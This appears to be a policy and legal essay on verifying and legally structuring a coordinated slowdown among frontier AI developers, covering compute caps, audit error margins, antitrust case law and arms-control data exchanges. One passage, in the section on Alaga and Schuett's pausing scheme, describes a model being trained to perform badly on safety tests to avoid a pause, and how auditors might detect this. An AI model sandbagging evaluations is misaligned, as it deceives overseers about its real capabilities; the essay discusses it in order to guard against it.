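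The AI Futures Project also proposes a way to avoid arguing over which computing jobs count as safety research. A company would spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and would publish nearly all the code and results of that research. Auditors would check only that the company had published the work, without judging whether it was about safety. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies might also keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models.

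A milestone limit stops a developer only at a certain point. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants to block models that reach capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Pachocki's common limits are also milestone limits. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He adds that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so decisions would be contentious and auditors could favour some companies over others.

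The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors, at a level such as 1% a month. Three companies at that level would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. The group calls the 1% threshold enormously high, but in its example it assumes that racing at full speed would bring a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover.

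A compute cap combined with a waiting period is easier to start with, because auditors can check both without first agreeing how dangerous a model is. Participants also needn't wait until they know how well safety research will work. In Gan's model, they lose little by committing to fixed shares of compute before they know this, unless the safety research also advances capabilities.

### How often to report, and how much error to accept

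Leicht doubts that quarterly reports would be frequent enough in 2027. Suppose a developer starts cheating on the first day of a quarter. The others might wait 90 days for the quarter to end, 30 for the report, 30 for the audit and 14 for a ruling, a total of 164 days. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier advances 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the cheater would gain about 7.5 points while the others stood still. If reports were fortnightly, reporting and auditing took a week each, and the ruling still took 14 days, the total would fall to 42 days and the gain to about 1.9 points.

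Nobody knows how many points would make a lead decisive. But 164 days is more than five months, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If progress were twice as fast, the cheater would gain 15 points in that time. The repeated game's condition on the detection lag assumes that a cheater loses its advantage once the others respond. A company with a decisive lead would keep its advantage, so meeting that condition wouldn't be enough.

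A sensible schedule would have developers report compute every two weeks and capability every quarter, because a capability index can't reliably detect even six weeks of progress. Developers could also give notice within a day or two of starting a large training run or of their staff first using a new model.

The participants should set the limit on the reported share below the limit they want for the true share. If a reported share could be three percentage points too low, they would have to cap the reported share at 17% to keep the true share under 20%. A developer that accepted a more accurate audit could have a higher cap, which would give honest developers a reason to pay for such an audit.

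### Who judges, and what follows a breach

An embedded evaluator can establish what happened, but because it depends on the developer for access, it would be in a difficult position if it also had to rule on whether there was a breach. Before any dispute arises, the participants could appoint a panel to make those rulings, much as arms-control treaties set up commissions. They should also choose the auditors together, since a developer that picked its own would be tempted to pick a lenient one. Refusing access would have to count as a breach, because otherwise a developer could hide cheating by refusing.

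If the only response to a breach is for everyone to resume racing, the participants will hesitate to use it. A milder response is to make the developer offset the excess by using less compute later. If it exceeded its limit by 50,000 H100-equivalents for a quarter, it would have to stay at least 50,000 below its limit for the next quarter. If auditors catch only half of all breaches, the reduction should be twice the excess, or developers would still gain compute on average by cheating. But the reduction can't undo what the developer learned from the extra experiments. If the developer refuses to make the reduction, the others could raise their own use to match the excess until it complies.

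A government could also fine the company. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties are harsh enough, interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient to verify how a company divides its compute.

### Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that triggers a pause when a model fails a safety test. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed proposal for a pause and describes its five steps:

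1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The steps can operate under four degrees of obligation:

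- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- **A pausing agreement.** The developers formally commit to one another.
- **A mutual auditor.** Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses.
- **A legal duty.** A statute requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

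Parts of the scheme have reappeared in the 2026 proposals. Favaro and Clark also want the terms to specify what starts and ends a pause. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, although it can't order either to stop. Felstead is interested in whether competitors could lawfully sign such an agreement.

The third step is the hardest to apply. A developer can't tell which of its models must stop until someone defines "similar", and the notice reveals that a competitor has reached the dangerous capability. The scheme also lets developers continue at full speed until a model fails, so Westover's objection about braking late applies to it.

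A company could avoid triggering a pause by training its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could train the model further on the tested tasks to see what it can really do, and have AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

### Three developers, two reports each

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar have each agreed to keep the true share of their compute used for capabilities research at or below 20% from April 1. Before then, frontier models were gaining about four points a quarter on the index all three developers use. The auditors believe each reported share is within three percentage points of the true share, and each index score is within two points of the true score.

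| Developer and quarter | Chips, in H100-equivalents | Capabilities share | Chips for capabilities | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, January–March | 1,000,000 | 64% | 640,000 | 184 |
| Alder, April–June | 1,100,000 | 15% | 165,000 | 184.5 |
| Birch, January–March | 1,200,000 | 60% | 720,000 | 186 |
| Birch, April–June | 1,300,000 | 16% | 208,000 | 193 |
| Cedar, January–March | 500,000 | 23% | 115,000 | 178 |
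| Cedar, April–June | 600,000 | 19% | 114,000 | 180.5 |

A change between two uncertain figures is more uncertain than either figure. If the errors are independent, the margin of error grows by a factor of √2, to about 4.2 percentage points for a change in share and 2.8 points for a change in the index.

Alder has clearly slowed. It cut the chips it uses for capabilities research by about three quarters, and their share of its total is within the limit even if the true figure is 18%. Its index rose by 0.5 points, and even with the full margin of error the rise would be 3.3, less than the usual four. The other developers should ask what new methods Alder is saving for its next training run, and check its count of 1.1 million chips against its suppliers' records.

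Birch made almost as large a cut, but its index rose by seven points, or at least 4.2 after allowing for error. It kept to the compute limit but would have broken a speed limit of, say, two points a quarter. Better algorithms probably don't explain the rise by themselves. If they improve sixfold a year, Birch's 208,000 chips could do what about 326,000 did three months earlier, less than half of the 720,000 it was using then.

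Birch may have trained most of the new model before April. Its rivals should ask when pretraining finished and how much of the model's compute Birch used after April 1. If Birch used very little, the index should level off in later reports. If it used a lot, the auditors should look for mislabelled jobs and rented chips.

Cedar's reported share fell by four percentage points, which is within the margin of error of 4.2, so the true share may not have fallen. It is now between 16% and 22%, and the report doesn't show whether Cedar is complying. Cedar's gain of 2.5 index points is consistent with either a halt or normal progress. Cedar also has 100,000 more chips, so even if the reported shares are exactly right, it is using almost as many for capabilities research as before.

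The others should ask why Cedar's share is uncertain by three points. If the auditors sampled too few jobs, they could reduce the margin to one point by sampling nine times as many. If they couldn't agree on which jobs were capabilities research, a larger sample won't help, and the panel will have to clarify the definition.

### False alarms

Suppose a compliant developer has a 5% chance of failing any single check because of measurement error. Three developers reporting three figures each quarter face 36 checks a year, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. If everyone resumed racing for good at the first alarm, the agreement would probably collapse within a year without anyone having cheated.

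Requiring a second check to confirm the first reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 9% a year. But if each check catches 80% of real breaches, both together catch only 64%. Waiting for the next quarterly report would give a cheater three more months, so the auditors should draw a new sample within days. They should keep the first alarm confidential until the second check is finished, so that rivals don't start preparing to race. These figures assume the two checks are independent, but if a bad definition caused the first alarm, it would probably cause the second too.

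### Ending the slowdown, leaving it or never joining

Anthropic has said it will extend its pretraining delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, The Straits Times reports. A joint slowdown needs an end condition that one company can't interpret for itself. A fixed end date is clear, but every participant can prepare to race on that day. A safety milestone fits the slowdown's purpose better, but the participants might never agree that they had reached it. They could set regular review dates and keep the limit in force until the panel finds they have met the milestone.

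When the slowdown ends, lifting the cap all at once could cause the rush that the cap was meant to prevent. A developer that went from using 20% of its compute for capabilities research to using 66% would have 3.3 times as much for that research overnight, and better algorithms to run on it. If the cap instead rose by 25% every three months, the same increase would take about 16 months.

A participant that wants to leave early could give 90 days' notice, during which it would keep reporting and stay within the limit. Exceeding the limit during that period would be a breach. The notice would give the others time to prepare and less reason to leave first. They could stay within the limit until the departing company exceeded it, then raise their own use only enough to match.

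Developers outside the arrangement can keep advancing, so the participants need to decide beforehand how much of their lead they are willing to lose. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company could commit to a speed limit with an exception if keeping to it would leave the company behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The exception makes the commitment safer to make but easier to escape, since a company could usually find some competitor to call less cautious.

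A measurable gap would be harder to abuse. Suppose the best outsider is eight months behind and advances at full speed while the participants advance at half speed. The gap would shrink to three months after 10 months and close after 16. The participants could agree to relax their limit when it reached three months. But a margin of error of 2.8 index points represents about two months of progress, so a measured gap of three months could be anywhere from one to five. An outsider that doesn't report its unreleased models could be closer still.

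A slowdown among the leaders can also slow outsiders, because some of them learn from the leaders' models and methods. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Outsiders could still help a participant get around its limit by doing research for it. To prevent this, the project proposes that participants agree not to buy AI-generated data from other companies or train on their customers' data.

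## Staying within competition law

Alder, Birch and Cedar promised one another to limit their research, accepted a common audit and agreed on what would follow a breach. American prosecutors would call a similar agreement among cement makers a cartel, and AI companies are not exempt from the same law. Economists also use the repeated game that gave the condition d^k ≥ 0.25 to explain how cartels survive, with "keep the price high" in place of "slow" and "undercut" in place of "race". Fast, accurate reports on each member help both kinds of agreement last.

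US courts are much more tolerant of competitors exchanging information than of competitors agreeing to produce less or develop more slowly. Anyone designing a joint slowdown should therefore consider the disclosure and the slowdown separately.

### Exchanging figures

The main US statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, and its Section 1 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means that no justification can save them. An exchange of information normally falls under the rule of reason unless it is part of a per se offence. Five cases shaped the law:

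| Case | What the competitors exchanged | Who could see it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Column* (1921) | Each hardwood mill's sales, prices, output and stocks | Members of the scheme | Illegal |
| *Maple Flooring* (1925) | Average costs and past sales, without names | Members, and buyers through the trade press | Legal |
| *Container* (1969) | The latest price to a particular customer | The rival that asked | Illegal |
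| *Gypsum* (1978) | Current prices, by telephone | The rival that asked | Convictions overturned, because prosecutors had to prove intent |
| *Todd v. Exxon* (2001) | Salaries, through consultants | Employers only | The suit could proceed |

The hardwood mills had something close to mutual disclosure. Their association could audit their reports, and a mill that stopped reporting stopped receiving the other mills' reports. The association also used the figures to urge the mills not to overproduce. The Supreme Court ruled against them, writing that "genuine competitors" do not send their rivals "the minutest details of their business". The flooring makers won four years later because they averaged their costs, reported only completed sales and let buyers read the results.

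In *Container*, makers of cardboard boxes occasionally asked one another for price quotes, and each answered expecting the others to do the same when it asked. The Court held that this was enough of an agreement, even though the companies had not agreed to charge any particular price. A scheme in which each developer reports on condition that the others do would easily meet that test. It could still be legal, but the developers couldn't defend it by saying that they had never agreed to anything.

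The gypsum companies said they telephoned rivals only to verify customers' claims of better offers elsewhere, and that they did so to comply with a law on price discrimination. The Court did not accept this as an excuse, but it said that exchanging information can make a market more competitive, and that the effect depends mostly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

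*Todd v. Exxon* is the most useful of the five for someone designing a disclosure scheme. A geologist at Exxon alleged that 14 oil companies had held down pay by exchanging salary data. Sonia Sotomayor, then an appeals judge, explained that exchanges are most dangerous when the information is current or concerns future plans, is detailed enough to trace to particular companies, and is hidden from the people on the other side of the market. The companies' meetings to discuss the results also counted against them.

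A slowdown needs information with most of these features, because no one can tell from an old average whether a particular company is cheating. US agencies once published conditions for information exchanges among hospitals, which lawyers in other industries also followed. The agencies would not normally challenge an exchange if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published statistic combined at least five companies, none with more than 25% of the total. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, five leading developers had a total of 6.13 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI had 28% and Google DeepMind 26%, so publishing even their combined total after more than three months would not have met the conditions. Failing to meet them didn't make an exchange illegal, and the agencies withdrew them in 2023, but nothing as definite has replaced them.

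Courts have less experience judging the competitive effects of exchanging compute figures and training schedules than of exchanging prices. Some of this information is still clearly sensitive. The date of a training run helps a rival predict a launch, and a company that knows its competitors have no launches planned can delay its own product or spend less on it. The market is also concentrated, as it was in *Container*.

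Cryptography and rounding don't remove the competition law problem. A report that says only that a developer is within an agreed limit reveals fewer trade secrets than any other kind, but it may be the most damaging in court because it shows that the developers agreed on a limit.

Uncertainty about the law probably deters some harmless cooperation too. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models already on sale. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has written the most detailed work on how competition law applies to AI safety agreements. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators.

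### How a shared auditor becomes the hub of a conspiracy

Competitors can form an illegal agreement without speaking to one another. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, each company deals only with a central party, the hub. These dealings, the spokes, are often legal on their own. The conspiracy also requires a rim, an understanding among the companies that each is acting because the others are.

In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us acted as the go-between for an agreement among competing toy manufacturers. The retailer wanted them to stop selling their best products to discount warehouse clubs. No manufacturer wanted to lose those sales alone, so Toys "R" Us told each one that its rivals would go along, and passed on complaints when one of them sold to the clubs anyway. In 2000, an appeals court upheld the finding of an illegal agreement among the manufacturers.

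METR now has separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and nothing suggests that either company's terms depend on the other's. If each company then told METR that it would cap its capabilities research for as long as METR confirmed the other was doing the same, METR would be carrying assurances between them and reporting breaches, much as Toys "R" Us did. METR itself could be liable, and being a nonprofit would not protect it.

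Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, finds the same weakness in the mutual-auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work. He thinks an independent auditor applying objective tests would at least let the developers argue that the rule of reason applies. He also says the auditor might be treated as a technical standards body, which US law already judges under that rule.

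A careful auditor could reduce the risk further. It could keep a separate team for each client, pass no unpublished figures between them, and publish each result to everyone at once. Each developer would choose its own limit and give its own reasons. METR could still collect two companies' compute shares for a past month and publish them together. That would be an agreement to exchange information, but the information would be about the past, available to customers, and separate from any promise to slow down. Under these precautions, however, no developer could formally make its restraint depend on anyone else's, which is the assurance the companies want.

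### Agreeing to slow

An agreement to slow is far riskier because the Supreme Court ordinarily treats agreements among competitors to limit output as illegal per se, as it does price fixing. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause would look like such an agreement, because rivals would be promising one another to hold back new models. If a judge agreed, the developers could not defend the pause as sensible.

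A developer that slows down by itself does not violate Section 1, which applies only to agreements. The promise in OpenAI's charter is a less clear case. The company says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the promise could then become an illegal agreement.

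His most important observation is that the features that would make a pause work would also be evidence against it. A written limit, regular declarations, a panel to rule on breaches and a notice period would each make a developer's promise more believable to the others. But plaintiffs, who normally struggle to prove that competitors agreed on anything, could produce the contract. A vaguer understanding would be harder to prove, but its vagueness would also give the developers less reason to trust it.

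The Supreme Court rejected a version of one obvious defence, safety, in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society forbade its members to compete on price for contracts, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so defendants could not argue that it was harmful in their industry.

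The developers could reply that the Supreme Court has occasionally declined to apply the per se rule when an arrangement was unfamiliar, or when a product could not exist without rules among competitors, as with a sports league. In 1993 an appeals court also told a trial judge to consider the social benefits of an agreement among universities on financial aid. But in 2021, in a case on college athletes, the Supreme Court repeated that social benefits don't excuse a restraint of trade. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient towards a monitored pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to the transactions.

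A compute cap might be slightly easier to defend than a pause. Dean and Larsen's imaginary company would have more to sell while it slowed down, so its lawyers could say that it had not limited output. A plaintiff would reply that customers also benefit when companies race to improve their products.

The companies also have to consider the consequences of misjudging the law. A private plaintiff who wins recovers three times the damage, and each participant can be liable for the harm that all of them caused. Violating Section 1 is also a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, though prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for price fixing, bid rigging and dividing markets. Felstead suggests that the prospect of years in court may put off a company's lawyers even if the company would eventually win.

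### Two groups of carmakers that held back technology

The closest precedents for a joint slowdown are two cases about car exhaust.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing on pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share their patents and presented their cooperation as a public service against smog. According to the complaint, they also agreed that none would install new equipment before a set date. In 1964 they told California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside manufacturers, the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

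The companies settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from agreeing on installation dates and from exchanging confidential technical information about pollution controls. No court ruled on the alleged conspiracy, so the case is a weak precedent. But it shows that the Justice Department was willing to treat an agreement about the pace of research as a violation, even when the companies described it as cooperation for the public good.

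In July 2021, the European Commission fined the Volkswagen group and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on exhaust cleaning in diesel cars. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, which turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more of it cleans better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 the three companies had agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, and had reassured one another that none would clean its exhaust much better than the law required. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, without price fixing or market division.

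The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, including their common design for the AdBlue filler neck and their shared quality standards for the liquid. By analogy, developers should face less legal risk if they agree on how to measure a model's capability than if they agree on a limit to that capability.

Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. The United States also offers leniency to the first company that confesses. Developers in an illegal slowdown would therefore have to worry that a rival might report them to the authorities, as well as that it might secretly race.

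Both groups of carmakers allegedly held back something that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back something they consider dangerous. This difference might persuade a prosecutor not to bring a case, but it is less likely to stop a private plaintiff. The developers' agreement would also take much the same form as the ones the carmakers allegedly made.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and expressly includes those that limit "technical development". An agreement can escape if it meets four conditions:

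- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Its restrictions are indispensable to that benefit.
- It leaves substantial competition in the market.

This gives developers a clearer way to make safety arguments than US law does, but the last condition would be hard to meet for an agreement that included every leading company. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. An American exemption would not bind the Commission, so companies that sell in Europe would have to comply with both sets of rules.

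### The argument since September

Amodei acknowledged the legal problem when he proposed pacing on September 12. He wanted the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a law to start providing this confidence.

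They may not disagree much. Altman was right that developers can admit evaluators and publish figures without a waiver. But his statement doesn't settle whether OpenAI could promise Anthropic to stay under a common cap, which would need a waiver.

On September 15, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that this was his personal opinion and that he did not name Anthropic. Ferguson argued that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies stop competing with one another. This is a serious objection to a joint cap combined with costly licensing, but a weaker one to letting companies compare a few figures, which would not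 make it harder for anyone to enter the market.

President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that his administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors. It describes the request as one for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. Critics of big companies also objected to the request, which Hanley and Rao (2026) called a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

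On September 18, within a week of the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, in federal court in California. *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made the subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and permission to represent subscribers nationwide.

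The plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's decision not to wait for one shows the companies meant to go ahead anyway. The complaint also cites Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

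The case is at an early stage. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have needed facts that suggest an agreement, not just that rivals behaved alike. Agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing to do something, and neither Altman nor Musk named a rate of progress. Lehane's remark may help the plaintiffs more than the essay does, depending on what the companies were working on. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers were harmed. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, and US law generally protects competitors who lobby together.

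Whatever its merits, the suit shows that friendly regulators would not be enough. Any customer can sue, and so can state attorneys general.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether a joint slowdown for safety would need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One wrote that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. The Chamber is itself a business lobby and published the answers without names, so they are only a rough guide to professional opinion. Still, they suggest that a company could not count on expert support for a broad exemption.

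### The lawful routes compared

Developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver implies, Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, contends. The routes differ in whom they protect a developer against and in how long they take:

| Route | What it protects | What stays exposed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure by one company | Publishing its own figures and setting its own limit | Statements that look like an offer to rivals | None |
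| Business review letter | A described plan, against a Justice Department suit | Private, state and foreign cases | Usually months |
| New agency guidelines | Conduct that fits them, against federal enforcers | Private, state and foreign cases | No date set |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, with the rule of reason and no triple damages | Agreements to limit output | Companies file notice within 90 days of signing |
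| Defense Production Act agreement | An approved plan, including against private suits | Anything outside the plan, and foreign cases | About three months in the 2020 emergency, after the first public meeting |
| Narrow exemption | Exchanges and some delays that address defined security risks | General pacing, and foreign cases | An act of Congress |
| Statute that compels disclosure or limits | Whatever the law requires | Anything the companies add by agreement | An act of Congress, then time to set up the system |

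Publishing its own figures is the only route a company can take today without anyone's permission, because it involves no agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with their loss curves. A company should still be careful how it explains its reasons. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a conference call that the company would stop fighting its only rival for customers if the rival did the same, and would resume the price war if it didn't. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. "We would slow down if the others verifiably did" has a similar structure. Anthropic can point to its concern for safety and its appeals to government, but a lawyer would prefer an unconditional statement such as "we are slowing down, for these reasons."

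The companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. During the pandemic in 2020, the department promised answers within a week of receiving the necessary information, so it can move quickly when it chooses. The letter would not bind a court or stop the *Buist* plaintiffs. It would suit a modest first step, such as giving an auditor aggregate compute figures to publish. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured this route, but the department answers to an administration that has already called the companies' larger request moat-digging.

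Guidelines would cover many plans at once. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones and, according to ProMarket, specifically asked about new technologies and data sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to cover AI safety and security. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may be more willing to clarify the law than to create exceptions to it. Felstead would like the new guidelines to specify when a pausing arrangement falls under the rule of reason. Judges could consider the guidelines but would not have to follow them.

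The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects joint research. Companies that notify the government are judged under the rule of reason and pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Developers could probably use the Act to build verification tools together, such as a test data centre or software for replaying samples of training. They couldn't use it for the slowdown itself, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow temporary restrictions that are linked to particular dangers and subject to review.

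The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection and requires no new legislation. Under Section 708, the president can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps the national defence. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials chair the meetings and keep records. Participants gain a defence against federal and state antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It held a public meeting in May and had a finished agreement in August.

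Nobody has used Section 708 to slow an industry down, and a court might doubt that a slowdown helps the national defence. An agreement to exchange figures on dangerous capabilities would be easier to justify. Either way, the companies would need the support of a president who opposes slowing AI, so this route is politically closed for now, even though the legal process is quick.

Congress is considering a narrow exemption. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on July 23. The House version appeared the same day with nine cosponsors from both parties, according to AIP's bill tracker (2026). Senator Schiff's office (2026) says the bill would protect companies that work together in good faith "exclusively to address a covered AI-security risk". The protection is an affirmative defence,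 so a company that was sued would have to show that it qualified.

Besides letting companies talk, the bill would let them coordinate limited delays or restrictions if they gave the Justice Department written notice, according to PRIA, a service that summarises legislation. Courts could halt conduct that harmed competition or increased the risk. In the House, Representative Latta offered similar wording on delays in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The Senate sponsors' main example of the risk is Chinese companies copying American models, and a supporter quoted by Senator Banks's office (2026) adds model theft and a serious loss of control. A delay to one dangerous model could fit the bill's purpose more easily than a standing cap on all capabilities research.

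Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the bill would stop legal doubt from deterring legitimate work. The bill has a precedent in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets competitors exchange information about cyberattacks. The bill's prospects are harder to judge. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The administration's hostility has made any such provision harder to pass.

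A statute that compels disclosure avoids the problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with anyone. California and the European Union already require some reports, but these go mostly to officials and mostly cover risk. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June, would require safety reports before new frontier models go into use, accident reports to a federal centre, and outside audits. Each violation could cost a developer $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under the bill, rivals would learn more about each other's safety than about their pace of development.

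Three newer proposals were before Congress in early December, as Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
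- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Only the third would give developers a common speed limit without any agreement among themselves. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so they would not begin until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

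## What arms-control data exchanges show

Competition law doesn't constrain governments that agree to limit their weapons, and for about a century some have exchanged figures on those weapons to make such agreements work. The fullest exchange covered the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. It ran from 1994 until 2023, apart from a 14-month gap.

### START and New START

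The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, after nine years of intermittent negotiation. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads. The two sides counted each missile as carrying the number of warheads agreed for its type, rather than counting every warhead, and inspectors could examine selected missiles to confirm that they carried no more than that. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that multiplying launchers by the agreed numbers gave an upper limit on the warheads a side could deploy, not necessarily the number it had deployed.

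New START replaced it in February 2011 and counted the warheads actually on missiles. Each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not in use. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes verification as less costly and complex than under START. The verification system had four parts that supported one another.

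Under New START, the United States and Russia kept a database of the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with a unique identifier for each missile and bomber. The first data were due within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017), and updates followed every six months. A missile found away from its listed location would be evidence of cheating.

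Between updates, each side notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so the United States knew when to look for it by satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* put the total at 19,852 notifications since 2011, or about six a day.

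Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only undeployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The Arms Control Association reported that the two sides had made 252 inspections by February 2018, which is the maximum for seven years. They had made 328 when the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020.

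Inspecting ten missiles a year gives a small sample. If Russia had put an extra warhead on one missile in twenty, ten random inspections would have had only a 40% chance of finding any of them. But Russia had roughly 500 deployed missiles, so this would have added about 25 warheads, less than 2% of the warhead limit. The inspections were good enough because any cheating they might miss would have been too small to matter much.

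A Bilateral Consultative Commission met at least twice a year to deal with disputes. In 2018, for example, Russia complained about how the United States had converted some submarine launchers and B-52 bombers so that they no longer counted toward the limits. Both governments had just announced that they were within those limits, and both kept exchanging data despite the complaint.

### How the exchange ended

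In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, and in November it postponed a meeting of the commission. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, blaming Western support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld its own data from March and its notifications from June. Both sides' weapons had changed little, but the dispute over Ukraine had ended the exchange. The commission couldn't help because one side could stop it from meeting.

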